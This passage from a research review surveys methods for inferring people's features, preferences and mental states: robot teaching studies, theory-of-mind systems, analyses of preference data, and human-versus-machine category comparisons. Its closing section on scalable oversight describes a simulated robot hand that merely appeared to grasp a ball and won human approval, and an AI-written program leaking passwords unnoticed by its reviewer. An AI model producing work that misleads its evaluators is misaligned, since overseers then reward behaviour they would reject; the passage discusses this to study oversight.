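The user study took place during the pandemic, so its 12 participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others: height above the table, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person. The features they taught were much more accurate than an untrained network and not reliably worse than features the researchers taught in the same simulator, although with so few participants a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

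When a participant taught one of three features and the robot already had the other two, the robot learned what the person wanted more accurately than a neural network trained directly on demonstrations. This advantage disappeared when participants taught all three features. The comparison somewhat favored the neural network, because the demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm.

The researchers told participants what each feature was and measured how closely the version the robot learned matched the researchers' formula. The study therefore shows that people can teach a robot a feature that someone has described to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether people can teach features they know only implicitly. They also expect abstract features such as comfort to be hard to teach, since a person may not know which movement would demonstrate them.

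### Asking which movements are similar

People can't always name the features they use, so Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask the easier question of which two are most similar. Suppose the arm carries a mug low over the left side of the desk, low over the right side, and high over the left side. Someone who thinks about height will pair the two low movements, and someone who thinks about the side of the desk will pair the two on the left.

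A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. If the person says that A and B are similar and C is the odd one out, training reduces

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. The expression is zero when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C by at least m. In a second stage, the person says which of two movements she prefers, and the robot learns a reward function that uses the new representation.

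Bobu and colleagues first tried learning a representation from the similarity answers of simulated people who used four known features. With 1,000 answers, the representation captured those features better than the alternatives did, but with 100 it was of little use for a realistic robot arm.

In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The researchers pooled the similarity answers to train one shared representation. It predicted the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, though by much less than in simulation. The predictions were almost as good for a person whose similarity answers the researchers left out of training.

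This last result is encouraging for robot makers, since new customers wouldn't have to answer hundreds of questions. But it also means the study reveals little about what is particular to one person's representation. The researchers had told all participants about the two features before asking the questions, and they say they almost "engineered" participants' internal representation. Some participants also struggled when the two features suggested different pairs. They may have chosen using the feature they cared about more, in which case their answers partly reflect their preferences.

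### Learning what matters in a video

The robots in these studies receive the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers. A robot that relies on a camera first has to work out which aspects of the image matter. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start with a network already trained to recognise images and adjust it using a person's rankings of videos. If she ranks three videos from best to worst, the method assumes that the middle one is closer to the best in her representation than the worst one is:

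P(middle is closer) = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

The distance d measures how much the image features in one video would have to change to match those in the other. After training, the robot receives reward for behavior that resembles, in this representation, a video she prefers.

In the 2023 study, a program with a known reward function supplied the rankings. In one task, that function rewarded the robot for pushing an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. After 150 rankings of three videos each, a robot using the learned reward succeeded about as often as one using the true reward.

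Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used rankings from real people to adjust how a robot arm picks up a bag of chips, picks up a cup, and puts a fork in a bowl. The arm had often squeezed the bag in the middle, but it learned to hold the bag by the edges so that the chips stayed whole. The method learned a representation from 20 human rankings and used it to generate many more rankings automatically. Tian and colleagues report that this cut the human data needed by a factor of five, which matters in practice because collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day.

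A representation learned from a person's rankings depends closely on what she likes. If she notices that the bag is red but doesn't care, her rankings won't show that colour is part of her representation. If she dislikes a crushed bag and a dropped bag equally, her rankings won't distinguish them, though she would never confuse the two. Similarity questions could, in principle, reveal both distinctions.

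### Combining a demonstration with an instruction

In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a person demonstrates a movement to a robot and adds a short instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot represents each moment of the movement with 19 numbers, including the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. The language model GPT-4o uses the instruction to mark which numbers are relevant, producing a list called a *mask*.

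The robot then learns a reward function from the demonstrations, with an extra penalty:

penalty = sum of |reward after a random change to one irrelevant number − reward before|

After an instruction about the laptop, for instance, the reward shouldn't change if someone stands in a different place. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but the robot could then never recover from a mistake in the mask. When Hwang and colleagues tried deletion with the language model's masks, the robot did poorly. With the penalty, it could still use a number that the language model had wrongly marked as irrelevant, if the demonstrations gave strong enough evidence that the number mattered.

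When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person was avoiding. A detour is informative because someone with nothing to avoid would have gone straight. Andi Peng and colleagues had earlier used a similar comparison. In tests with simulated preferences about the table, the laptop or the person, GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

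| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 79% | 100% |
| vague | 53% | 91% |
| vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying a vague instruction helped the language model leave out irrelevant numbers, but not find more of the relevant ones. Leaving a relevant number out of the mask is the more serious mistake, because the penalty then discourages the robot from using something the person cares about.

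In the main simulation, the simulated person could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gave 242 possible preferences. A method that used the instructions without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy as the method with masks. Hwang and colleagues then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm from two experts, who acted out 50 preset preferences. The method with the language model's masks lost 45% less reward from choosing worse paths than the method without masks.

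The masks combine what the person says with the language model's general knowledge of what such instructions usually mean. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may be worried about spills, in which case the mug's tilt also matters. The language model might not infer this. If she is thinking about how full the mug is, no mask can help, because the 19 numbers don't include it. The robot would again attribute her behaviour to the features it happens to have.

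### Whether the robot has learned the person's representation

Most of these methods ask the person for something beyond ordinary actions, such as traces, similarity judgements, rankings or instructions. This makes sense for a robot, since actions alone often can't separate what people want from how they see the task, but it takes more effort from the person. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that robots with better structured representations do better at their tasks but always require more work from people. Two of the methods do draw conclusions from ordinary actions, but the confidence estimate shows only that a feature may be missing, and GPT-5's clarifications are limited to choices among objects the robot already knows.

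A robot can perform well without representing the task as the person does. If the laptop always stands on the left, a robot that avoids the left half of the desk will do as well as one that avoids the laptop. Moving the laptop would show which of the two the robot is avoiding, and several of these studies tested the robot with objects in new places.

Other differences wouldn't show up in any arrangement. Suppose a person thinks about closeness to the laptop and height above the table, and minds closeness three times as much as height. A robot could store only the sum and the difference of the two. Because 2(closeness + height) + (closeness − height) = 3 × closeness + height, the robot could still rank every path exactly as she does.

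Bobu and colleagues propose to measure the match between two representations separately from performance:

match = −(error in predicting the person's features from the robot's) − λ × (number of features the robot has)

The prediction may use only weighted sums of the robot's features, and λ sets the penalty for having too many features. This measure would reveal both a missing laptop feature and a list full of irrelevant ones. But the robot that stores the sum and difference of closeness and height would still get a perfect score, because weighted sums of those two features recover the original ones.

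The measure also requires the values of the person's own features, which nobody can observe. In the user studies of feature traces and similarity questions, the researchers compared what the robot had learned with the features they had described to participants, but didn't check which features participants had in mind. A robot study could check this by letting people correct the arm however they like and then asking what they were trying to change, much as Rafferty and colleagues asked people what they thought the spaceship's buttons did.

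## Language models and large records of human choices

A tutor whose list lacks a student's misconception, or a robot whose list lacks a relevant feature, attributes the person's behaviour to something else on the list. Language models could help to write better lists, because their training text contains many accounts of why people do things. Researchers use these models to follow a person's actions and propose goals and beliefs that would explain them, or to go through thousands of recorded choices and name features that may explain those choices.

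### Proposing explanations and weighing them

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with inverse planning. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet for a customer. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

The language model first picks the mental variables that seem necessary, here what Kavya saw and what she believes. It suggests a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that link them, and Bayes' rule then gives an answer. In this case the answer is 50%, so the system adds Kavya's goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she knew to be damaged, so she probably believes they are fresh. When extra variables don't help enough, the system looks further back in time.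 It compares the possible models by

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

The uncertainty is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 for an even split between two answers. The weight α biases the system toward simple models.

AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five test sets, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. The gain was smallest on short stories like Kavya's (from 82.4% to 86.9%) and largest on questions about a person looking for things in a simulated home (from 44.0% to 75.5%). An earlier system of this kind, BIP-ALM, required researchers to specify the variables by hand. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that BIP-ALM could deal only with goals and beliefs about where objects are in a home.

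The score is higher when the answer is more confident, whether or not it is right. Suppose the question is whether Alice prefers the bakery or the franchise, and the language model first proposes a model of her that contains only her goal. Her walk makes the franchise about 95% probable, so the system stops without modeling what she knows about the door. In Kavya's case, the system stops at any score of at least −0.693, so even a moderate leaning toward one of two answers is enough.

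AutoToM infers goals, beliefs and what a person has seen. Its language model could describe Alice's construal as a belief, such as "all the buildings are solid", which would explain her walk. But the system has no variable for something a person knows but isn't thinking about.

### Learning to infer goals without labels

AutoToM is slow because it calls a language model many times for each question. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small models to do a similar job in one step. During training, the model receives a record of what someone has done so far and produces several hypotheses m about that person's mental state, each with a probability q. Its reward is

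reward = Σ q × log(P(actions | m) × P(m)) − Σ q × log q

The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible in themselves and make the actions probable. The second discourages the model from assigning all the probability to one hypothesis. Neither sum requires a record of what the person was actually thinking.

If P(actions | m) × P(m) is 0.08 for one hypothesis and 0.02 for the other, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that assigns those probabilities scores −2.30. A model that assigns all its probability to the first hypothesis scores −2.53, as does one that splits it evenly between the two.

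The prior P(m) guards against explanations that would fit any action. Without it, a model can score well by generating the hypothesis that the person wants every object in the house, because that hypothesis fits whatever she picks up.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In a grid, a simulated person brings together two of eight coloured objects, and the observer has to work out which two. In a simulated home, the questions are about the goals and beliefs of someone looking for an object. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

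| Observer | Grid | Home |
|---|---|---|
| small Qwen model before training | 37.7% | 42.8% |
| small Qwen model after MindZero training | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 50.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| AutoToM with GPT-5.2 | 57.3% | 76.5% |
| AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash | 47.0% | 80.2% |

The result in the grid is impressive for such a small model, but unlike the others, it had trained on 2,400 questions about the same kind of simulated person. In the home, AutoToM with a strong language model did better. AutoToM may have done poorly in the grid because it relies on a language model to judge how probable each step is, whereas a planning program made those judgements when MindZero trained for the grid. AutoToM also worked from a written description of the grid instead of a picture.

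The researchers then used the inferred goals to direct a helper that fetches objects while the person works. In the grid, the best MindZero model made the simulated person 24.5% faster. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash made no difference, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round. MindZero had an advantage here too, since it was told in its instructions that the person always goes for the nearer object first.

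The most useful test involved 12 students who did household tasks in the simulated home. They worked 19.7% faster with MindZero's help and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash's, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. With the untrained small model's help, they worked only 2.6% faster. The researchers set the tasks and so knew the students' goals, which makes this good evidence that such systems can infer a real person's goal early enough to help. The test provides no evidence about construals, because a helper can fetch the right plate without knowing what the student has overlooked.

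### Correcting a false belief at the right time

Alice's observer would help most by telling her about the door. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of help. In one of its simulated scenes, David is wrong about where an apple is. A robot should leave him alone while he is busy with something else, and bring him the apple from the refrigerator when he looks for it and can't find it.

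The MindClaw system keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it to be. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the scenes where someone needed help, and completed the task in 14%. GPT-5.4 on its own managed about 11% and 4%. Most of the language models rarely intervened when nobody needed help, but mainly because they rarely intervened at all. One never acted, and another did nothing in 99% of scenes. A robot that never acts averages 50% on the two measures of timing, so the average alone makes these models look better than they are.

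When the researchers removed the table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks, so keeping track of what a person believes is clearly useful to this robot. But the table follows what each person has had a chance to see, so the robot infers rather little from their actions. The table also records only the locations of objects. In Duncker's candle puzzle, it would correctly show that the person knows where the box of tacks is, but not that she sees the box only as a container.

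### Inferring motives from screenshots

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why people use their computers as they do. Their program takes screenshots over several days, and language models turn these into short observations. Another language model looks for patterns among one day's observations and suggests motives, then repeats the process across days. The same observation can support several motives. Someone who juggles administrative tasks may be taking on too much if she also volunteers for extra work, or procrastinating if she leaves more important tasks unfinished.

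Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the inferred motives as more revealing than factual statements from an existing system (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In a second study, 12 people rated proposals for what an AI assistant could do for them. They rated proposals based on the inferred motives as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and just as useful.

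Participants' own ratings are the only check on the inferred motives. Zhao and colleagues argue that people often struggle to say what motivates them, which is a good reason to infer motives from behaviour but also a reason not to rely on people's ratings of those motives. Some of the statements would fit many people. One participant, for instance, read that he or she pursues several commitments without a clear focus. Participants did not rate statements based on someone else's screen, which would have shown how much of their agreement was specific to them.

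The system sometimes infers more than the evidence supports. It inferred that cooking with friends was getting in the way of one man's research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. Another participant, who had recorded her screen during spring break, didn't recognise her usual self in the system's inferences. Motives are closer to goals than to construals. They may explain why someone keeps putting off a report, but not which parts of the report she has in mind when she plans her week.

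### Answering questions about stories

Many tests of whether language models understand other minds consist of questions about stories. The narrator of Kavya's story says that the monkey came in "unbeknownst to her", so a reader can answer the question without considering anything she does. Such a question tests reading comprehension as much as inference from behaviour. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also warn that programs generate many of these stories and questions from templates, which may introduce biases.

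The questions about the simulated home depend more on behaviour. In one, Mary has been trying to get a dish bowl and walks from the bedroom towards the kitchen, and the observer has to judge whether she thinks there is a bowl in the kitchen. Because the question states her goal, a correct answer has to come from her movements and the layout of the home. But the observer chooses between only two answers and answers only once. *MindZero* and *MindHelper* both argue that helping someone is harder, since the observer has to come up with the possibilities and keep revising them. In the grid, Gemini-3-Flash answered 68% of the questions correctly but gave no useful help, which supports this argument. Poor help can also have other causes, though, such as misreading a picture or choosing the wrong action.

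None of these four studies tests whether a system can separately infer what someone wants and what they have overlooked. Rane and colleagues' mazes would suit such a test because the four walkers cover every combination of preference and construal. A language model would have to receive only the walkers' paths and a map, without the hint about notches that the human participants had.

### Turning choices into features

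Companies that train language models collect huge numbers of human choices. Typically, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The companies record which answer the person picked, but seldom the reason.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for the reasons in four steps.

1. A program turns each answer into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other.
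2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that breaks data down into a few parts, learns to describe these differences with 32 features. On average, only four of them apply to any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second language model then judges other pairs by that description. If its judgements don't match the feature, the researchers drop it.
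4. A regression estimates how much each feature z affects the choice:

P(the person picks A) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A large positive β means people tend to pick the answer with more of the feature, after controlling for length.

The first three steps don't use people's picks, so they show only which preferences the record could reveal. A pick can reveal a preference for some quality only if the two answers differ in it. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the record can't show whether people care about politeness.

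*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's picks instead. The method gives a language model a pair of answers, along with the one that was picked, and has it propose rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then removes near-duplicate rules, has a language model apply each remaining rule to the other pairs, and keeps the rules that agree best with people's picks. This testing is essential because it is easy to invent a reason for a choice one has already seen. When the researchers left it out, the results got worse on every dataset.

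They also tested the method on 30 invented pairs whose winners followed three known rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The method often recovered rules close to these. Like the test with simulated drivers, this shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The assumption here is that a few short rules decide every choice.

### What the features predict

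Movva and colleagues analysed seven collections of choices. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from different language models, and the Reddit data are based on votes for comments. For the other three collections in the table, researchers or companies recruited people to talk to language models and compare the answers. The last column shows how much more or less often an answer with the feature wins, with length held constant.

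| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | has headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14% |
| PRISM | avoids giving opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
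| Reddit | makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3% |

How well all the features together predict people's picks can be tested by comparing two pairs of answers, one in which the person picked the first answer and one in which the person picked the second. In 67% of such comparisons, the features give the first answer a higher chance in the pair where the person picked it. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a neural network trained directly on the picks achieves 77%. So a handful of readable features captures much of what is predictable but misses a good deal.

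The effects vary from one collection to another and sometimes reverse. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Similarly, Findeis and colleagues found that a rule favouring neutrality over information agreed with 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% on LMArena. The same person may enjoy a joke on Reddit and be annoyed by it when asking for help, so these reversals need not mean that the people in each collection have different values. Either way, an observer can't assume that a weight estimated in one setting will hold in another.

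Averages also hide differences between people in the same setting. In Community Alignment, people on the whole strongly prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Letting this one preference vary from person to person, using up to 16 conversations from each, improved predictions by about one percentage point.

### Why a predictive feature may not be the reason

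A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes its small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use this example to show that a standard preference model treats class size and alphabetical order as equally plausible reasons for the choice. They connect this ambiguity to the *inversion problem*, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' (2024) term for the difficulty of inferring mental states from behaviour.

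In records of answers, the longer ones are often more thorough. Suppose the longer answer is more thorough in 80% of pairs, and a woman ignores length and picks the more thorough answer 90% of the time. She will then pick the longer answer in 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so length predicts her choices well. The pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough show that she isn't choosing by length, because she picks the longer answer in only 10% of them, while someone who cared only about length would usually pick it.

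A regression that includes both features uses those pairs, but it works properly only if the method measures both features well. A computer can count words exactly, while a language model that judges thoroughness will make mistakes. If it is wrong in 20% of pairs, length becomes as good a guide to real thoroughness as the language model's judgement. The regression will then give the two features equal weight, although the woman ignores length. Controlling for length therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining effects reflect what people had in mind. Movva and colleagues note that their features may not be causes.

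The finding about sustainability shows that a feature can mislead. Three quarters of the people in Community Alignment describe themselves as politically left or centre, so they seem unlikely to object to protecting the environment. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request, so people were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. A system that learned to avoid the subject would do badly with someone who asked about it.

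Findeis and colleagues found that the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57% of relevant choices on LMArena. Probably no one follows that rule on purpose. The researchers say they can't verify whether people used any of their rules, and that several sets of rules may explain the same choices equally well.

Alice's problem also arises in these records. Earlier work that Findeis and colleagues cite found that people sometimes prefer an assertive answer to a truthful one. A person who picks a confident answer with a factual error may not mind the error, or may not have noticed it. Either way, the record is the same and accuracy gets a low weight. Researchers could point out the error and ask her to choose again. If she switches, she had probably missed it, although pointing it out might also have made it seem more important to her.

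### Asking people for their reasons

In part of Community Alignment, people wrote down why they preferred an answer. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check whether the written reason matched any of the roughly four features that applied to the pair. The reason matched in 60.4% of cases, but it still matched in 33.3% when the researchers substituted four features that didn't apply, so many of the matches are probably loose. People also don't always know why they chose something. The comparison shows that the features are related to people's reasons, but using them to infer one person's reason for one choice would be risky.

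*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people about features when they make a choice. If someone says she prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, she also hints that its weight doesn't matter to her, so her answer is more informative than the choice alone. But she might also have left out weight because the two mushrooms weighed about the same, or because she never thought about it.

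Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a method that lets people correct the inferred reasons. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas or action and humour for films. In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, with 20 pairs per person. The ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For films, though, ten dimensions chosen only because the films varied most along them did about as well, so good prediction alone does not show that people think in terms of the named dimensions.

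Some participants also saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they liked action films, and could keep or remove each one. This improved predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no reliable difference for films. Participants still clearly preferred the summaries of their film taste that included their corrections. The corrections may have been right but added little to what the choices already showed. People may also prefer a summary because it repeats what they have just said. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about studies such as Zhao and colleagues', in which the only evidence for an inferred motive is that the person agrees with it.

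## Comparisons of human and machine categories

Language models can name features that may explain people's choices, but that doesn't show that they group things as people do. A machine that groups things differently may misinterpret a person's choices, much as the robot without a laptop feature misinterpreted a push.

### Which object doesn't belong

To compare human and machine categories, researchers need a task that both people and machines can do. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. If the objects are a fox, a cat and a starfish, and she picks the starfish, she considers the fox and the cat the most similar pair, though she doesn't have to say what they have in common.

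Martin Hebart and colleagues used this task in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (2020). Their 1,854 objects form about a billion possible triplets. According to *How the mind sees the world*, around 5,000 people gave 1.46 million answers, covering only 0.14% of the triplets. The researchers expected a small number of properties to account for most of the answers.

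Their model gives every object a value of zero or more on each of several dimensions. The similarity S of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their values. The probability that a person pairs a with b and rejects c is

P(a and b belong together) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Suppose the fox and the cat each have a value of 2 for being furry and the starfish has 0, while the fox and the starfish each have 1 for a sandy background and the cat has 0. The similarity is 4 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, so a person picks the starfish as the odd one out 94% of the time. If the nonzero values were 1 for fur and 2 for sand, the person would pick the cat 94% of the time.

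A program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until they make people's answers probable, with a penalty that pushes most values to zero. Researchers name each dimension only afterwards, by working out what the objects with the highest values on it share. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences gives examples such as "can move", "is valuable" and "is animal-related" in *From fluffy to valuable*. The collection later grew to 4.7 million answers, from which Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) derived 68 dimensions in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*.

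These dimensions, like most of the representations in the experiments on learning and sorting, come from choices. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* checks them by using them to predict brain activity in three volunteers who looked at pictures of the objects. The choices came from 12,340 other people, so this check concerns what people have in common.

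People also disagree with one another so much that even a perfect model could predict only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022).

### What vision models notice

Mahner and colleagues gave the same task to VGG-16, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each triplet, they counted the two images that produced the most similar activity inside the network as its choice. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices and compared them with the 68 human dimensions.

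Two experts then judged whether each dimension was about appearance (such as "round" or "green"), meaning (such as "food" or "technology"), or both. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network relied much more on appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

An observer that gives colour too much weight can mispredict a person's choices even if its network recognises every object correctly. Suppose a woman keeps choosing toy animals over toy cars, and all the animals in the shop happen to be green. The observer will expect her to choose a green car over a brown horse.

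Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested where models and people differ most. They collected new odd-one-out judgements, from 473 people according to the 2024 preprint, for three kinds of triplet: objects from quite different categories, objects from a single category that required fine distinctions, and two objects from one category with one outsider. The table shows how often the models picked the same object as most people.

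| Triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | One person compared with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| different broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two from one category, one outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the models did well at the boundaries between categories, which many of them had learned to recognise. They did worst at relating broad categories to one another. For example, one model placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

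### Retraining models on human judgements

The human answers covered too few images to retrain a large vision model directly. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that a model retrained this way would quickly overfit to those images and forget much of what it had learned. The Google DeepMind team therefore worked in three steps.

1. They took a strong vision model, left it unchanged, and learned a simple linear transformation of its output that made its choices resemble the 4.7 million human ones. They also fitted it to how uncertain people seemed to be about each triplet.
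2. This "teacher" then judged 10 million triplets drawn from more than a million other photographs.
3. They retrained several "student" models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including how close each decision was.

The teacher matched 61.7% of human answers to triplets it hadn't trained on, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%. The students' similarity judgements also became more like people's. On the broad categories, the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.5. Retraining made them better at other tasks too. When they had to learn categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

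On two kinds of triplet, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. If 62% of people pick the starfish in a triplet, a model that always picks it will always agree with the majority, while a randomly chosen person will agree 62% of the time. Higher agreement therefore doesn't make the models more humanlike than people. They learned to match people's choices in aggregate, and may be wrong about any one person's. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore the context of a judgement.

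The missing context is a bigger problem for inferring construals. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, gives the example of a coffee mug. Someone putting it away in a cupboard groups it with the glasses, but someone packing a moving box considers its size and shape and puts it wherever it fits. The standard odd-one-out task gives people no purpose, so it can't show which grouping a person will use when they have one. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* partly addresses this by telling people whether to judge by appearance, by concept, or by where they would find the objects. But in an ordinary task, people work out for themselves what to attend to.

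The dimensions are therefore more like a vocabulary people could use to build construals. A retrained model is more likely to have a category for drinkware and to weight it reasonably, but it still has to infer from the half-packed box that the person isn't using that category now.

### Do human-like categories help a machine learn values?

A machine that learns from feedback has to predict from a person's reaction to one action how they would react to other actions. If someone objects when it steals a quarter from a shopkeeper, it should predict that they would also object to it leaving a taxi without paying. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a machine makes such predictions better if it judges similarity as people do.

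The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions. In one survey, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. In another, 200 people each rated actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, such as morality, honesty or loyalty. The researchers averaged the ratings, about 20 for each action or pair.

A simple learning program started without access to the value ratings. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten available actions and received that action's average rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. It estimated the value of untried actions from the ratings of similar ones. It learned on 25 of the actions and then, without further learning, chose among the other 25. The researchers repeated this with similarity judgements from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

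When the similarity judgements correlated more closely with people's, the program did better with new moral choices. Its choices were more moral on average (correlation 0.63), and fewer were rated below 50 (correlation −0.69). Judging how new actions resembled familiar ones mattered most. The pattern was similar but often weaker for most other values. The exception was a scale of how difficult each action was, where human-like similarities didn't help with new actions.

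The results were less clear while the programs were still learning. The correlation with average morality was only 0.36, and programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly actions just under the cutoff, and that these programs chose far fewer very bad ones. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that human-like similarities make learning safer, but it depends on measuring harm by how bad the actions are as well as by how many fall below the cutoff.

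A control experiment compared the human similarity judgements with a deliberately useless measure that counted actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length.

| Source of similarities | Average morality while learning | Choices below 50, out of 1,000 | Average morality of new choices | New choices below 50, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| length of description | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |

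This is a large difference, but people may already take morality into account when they judge similarity. Stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver seem alike partly because both are wrong. If so, people's similarity judgments gave the program some information about the values it was supposed to learn. The judgments would still be useful to someone building such a program, but the result would be less surprising.

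Wynn and colleagues report that correlations as weak as 0.13 are highly significant. With only 20 language models, a correlation that weak would not be statistically reliable, so the tests must count each model's 100 repeated runs separately. The repeated runs show that the results for these models are stable, but they are weaker evidence about other models.

In a further experiment, nine language models chose the actions themselves after reading the earlier ratings. Human-like similarities had a correlation of just 0.1 with average reward, because nearly all the models had already learned a lot about human morality in training and avoided immoral actions from the start. The advantage of human-like categories should be greatest for values that a system hasn't already learned, such as one particular person's preferences. The study doesn't test this, because every value the program learned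 was an average over 20 people.

### When the evaluator misjudges what the machine did

Unlike in the earlier cases, a person giving feedback may be wrong about which action she is judging. In an early experiment on learning from feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to argue that an observer should treat feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. Her approval then shows that she likes grasping, so the robot doesn't learn to hold its hand in front of the ball.

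Their model has one set of weights for what the person cares about, but two descriptions of each event:

value to her = sum of (amount of each feature present × her weight for it)

feedback = sum of (amount of each feature she believes is present × her weight for it)

Suppose a woman reviews computer programs written by an AI system. She gives 5 points to a program that works and subtracts 8 if it leaks passwords, but she doesn't notice every leak.

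| Program | What is true of it | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | works, leaks passwords | works | 5 |
| B | works | works | 5 |
| C | works, leaks passwords | works, leaks passwords | −3 |

An observer who sees her ratings of A and B and assumes she notices everything concludes that she doesn't mind leaks. An observer who knows what she believes learns from the same ratings only that a working program is worth 5 to her. From her rating of C, this observer then learns that a leak lowers a program's value by 8, so program A is worth −3 to her, even though she rated it 5.

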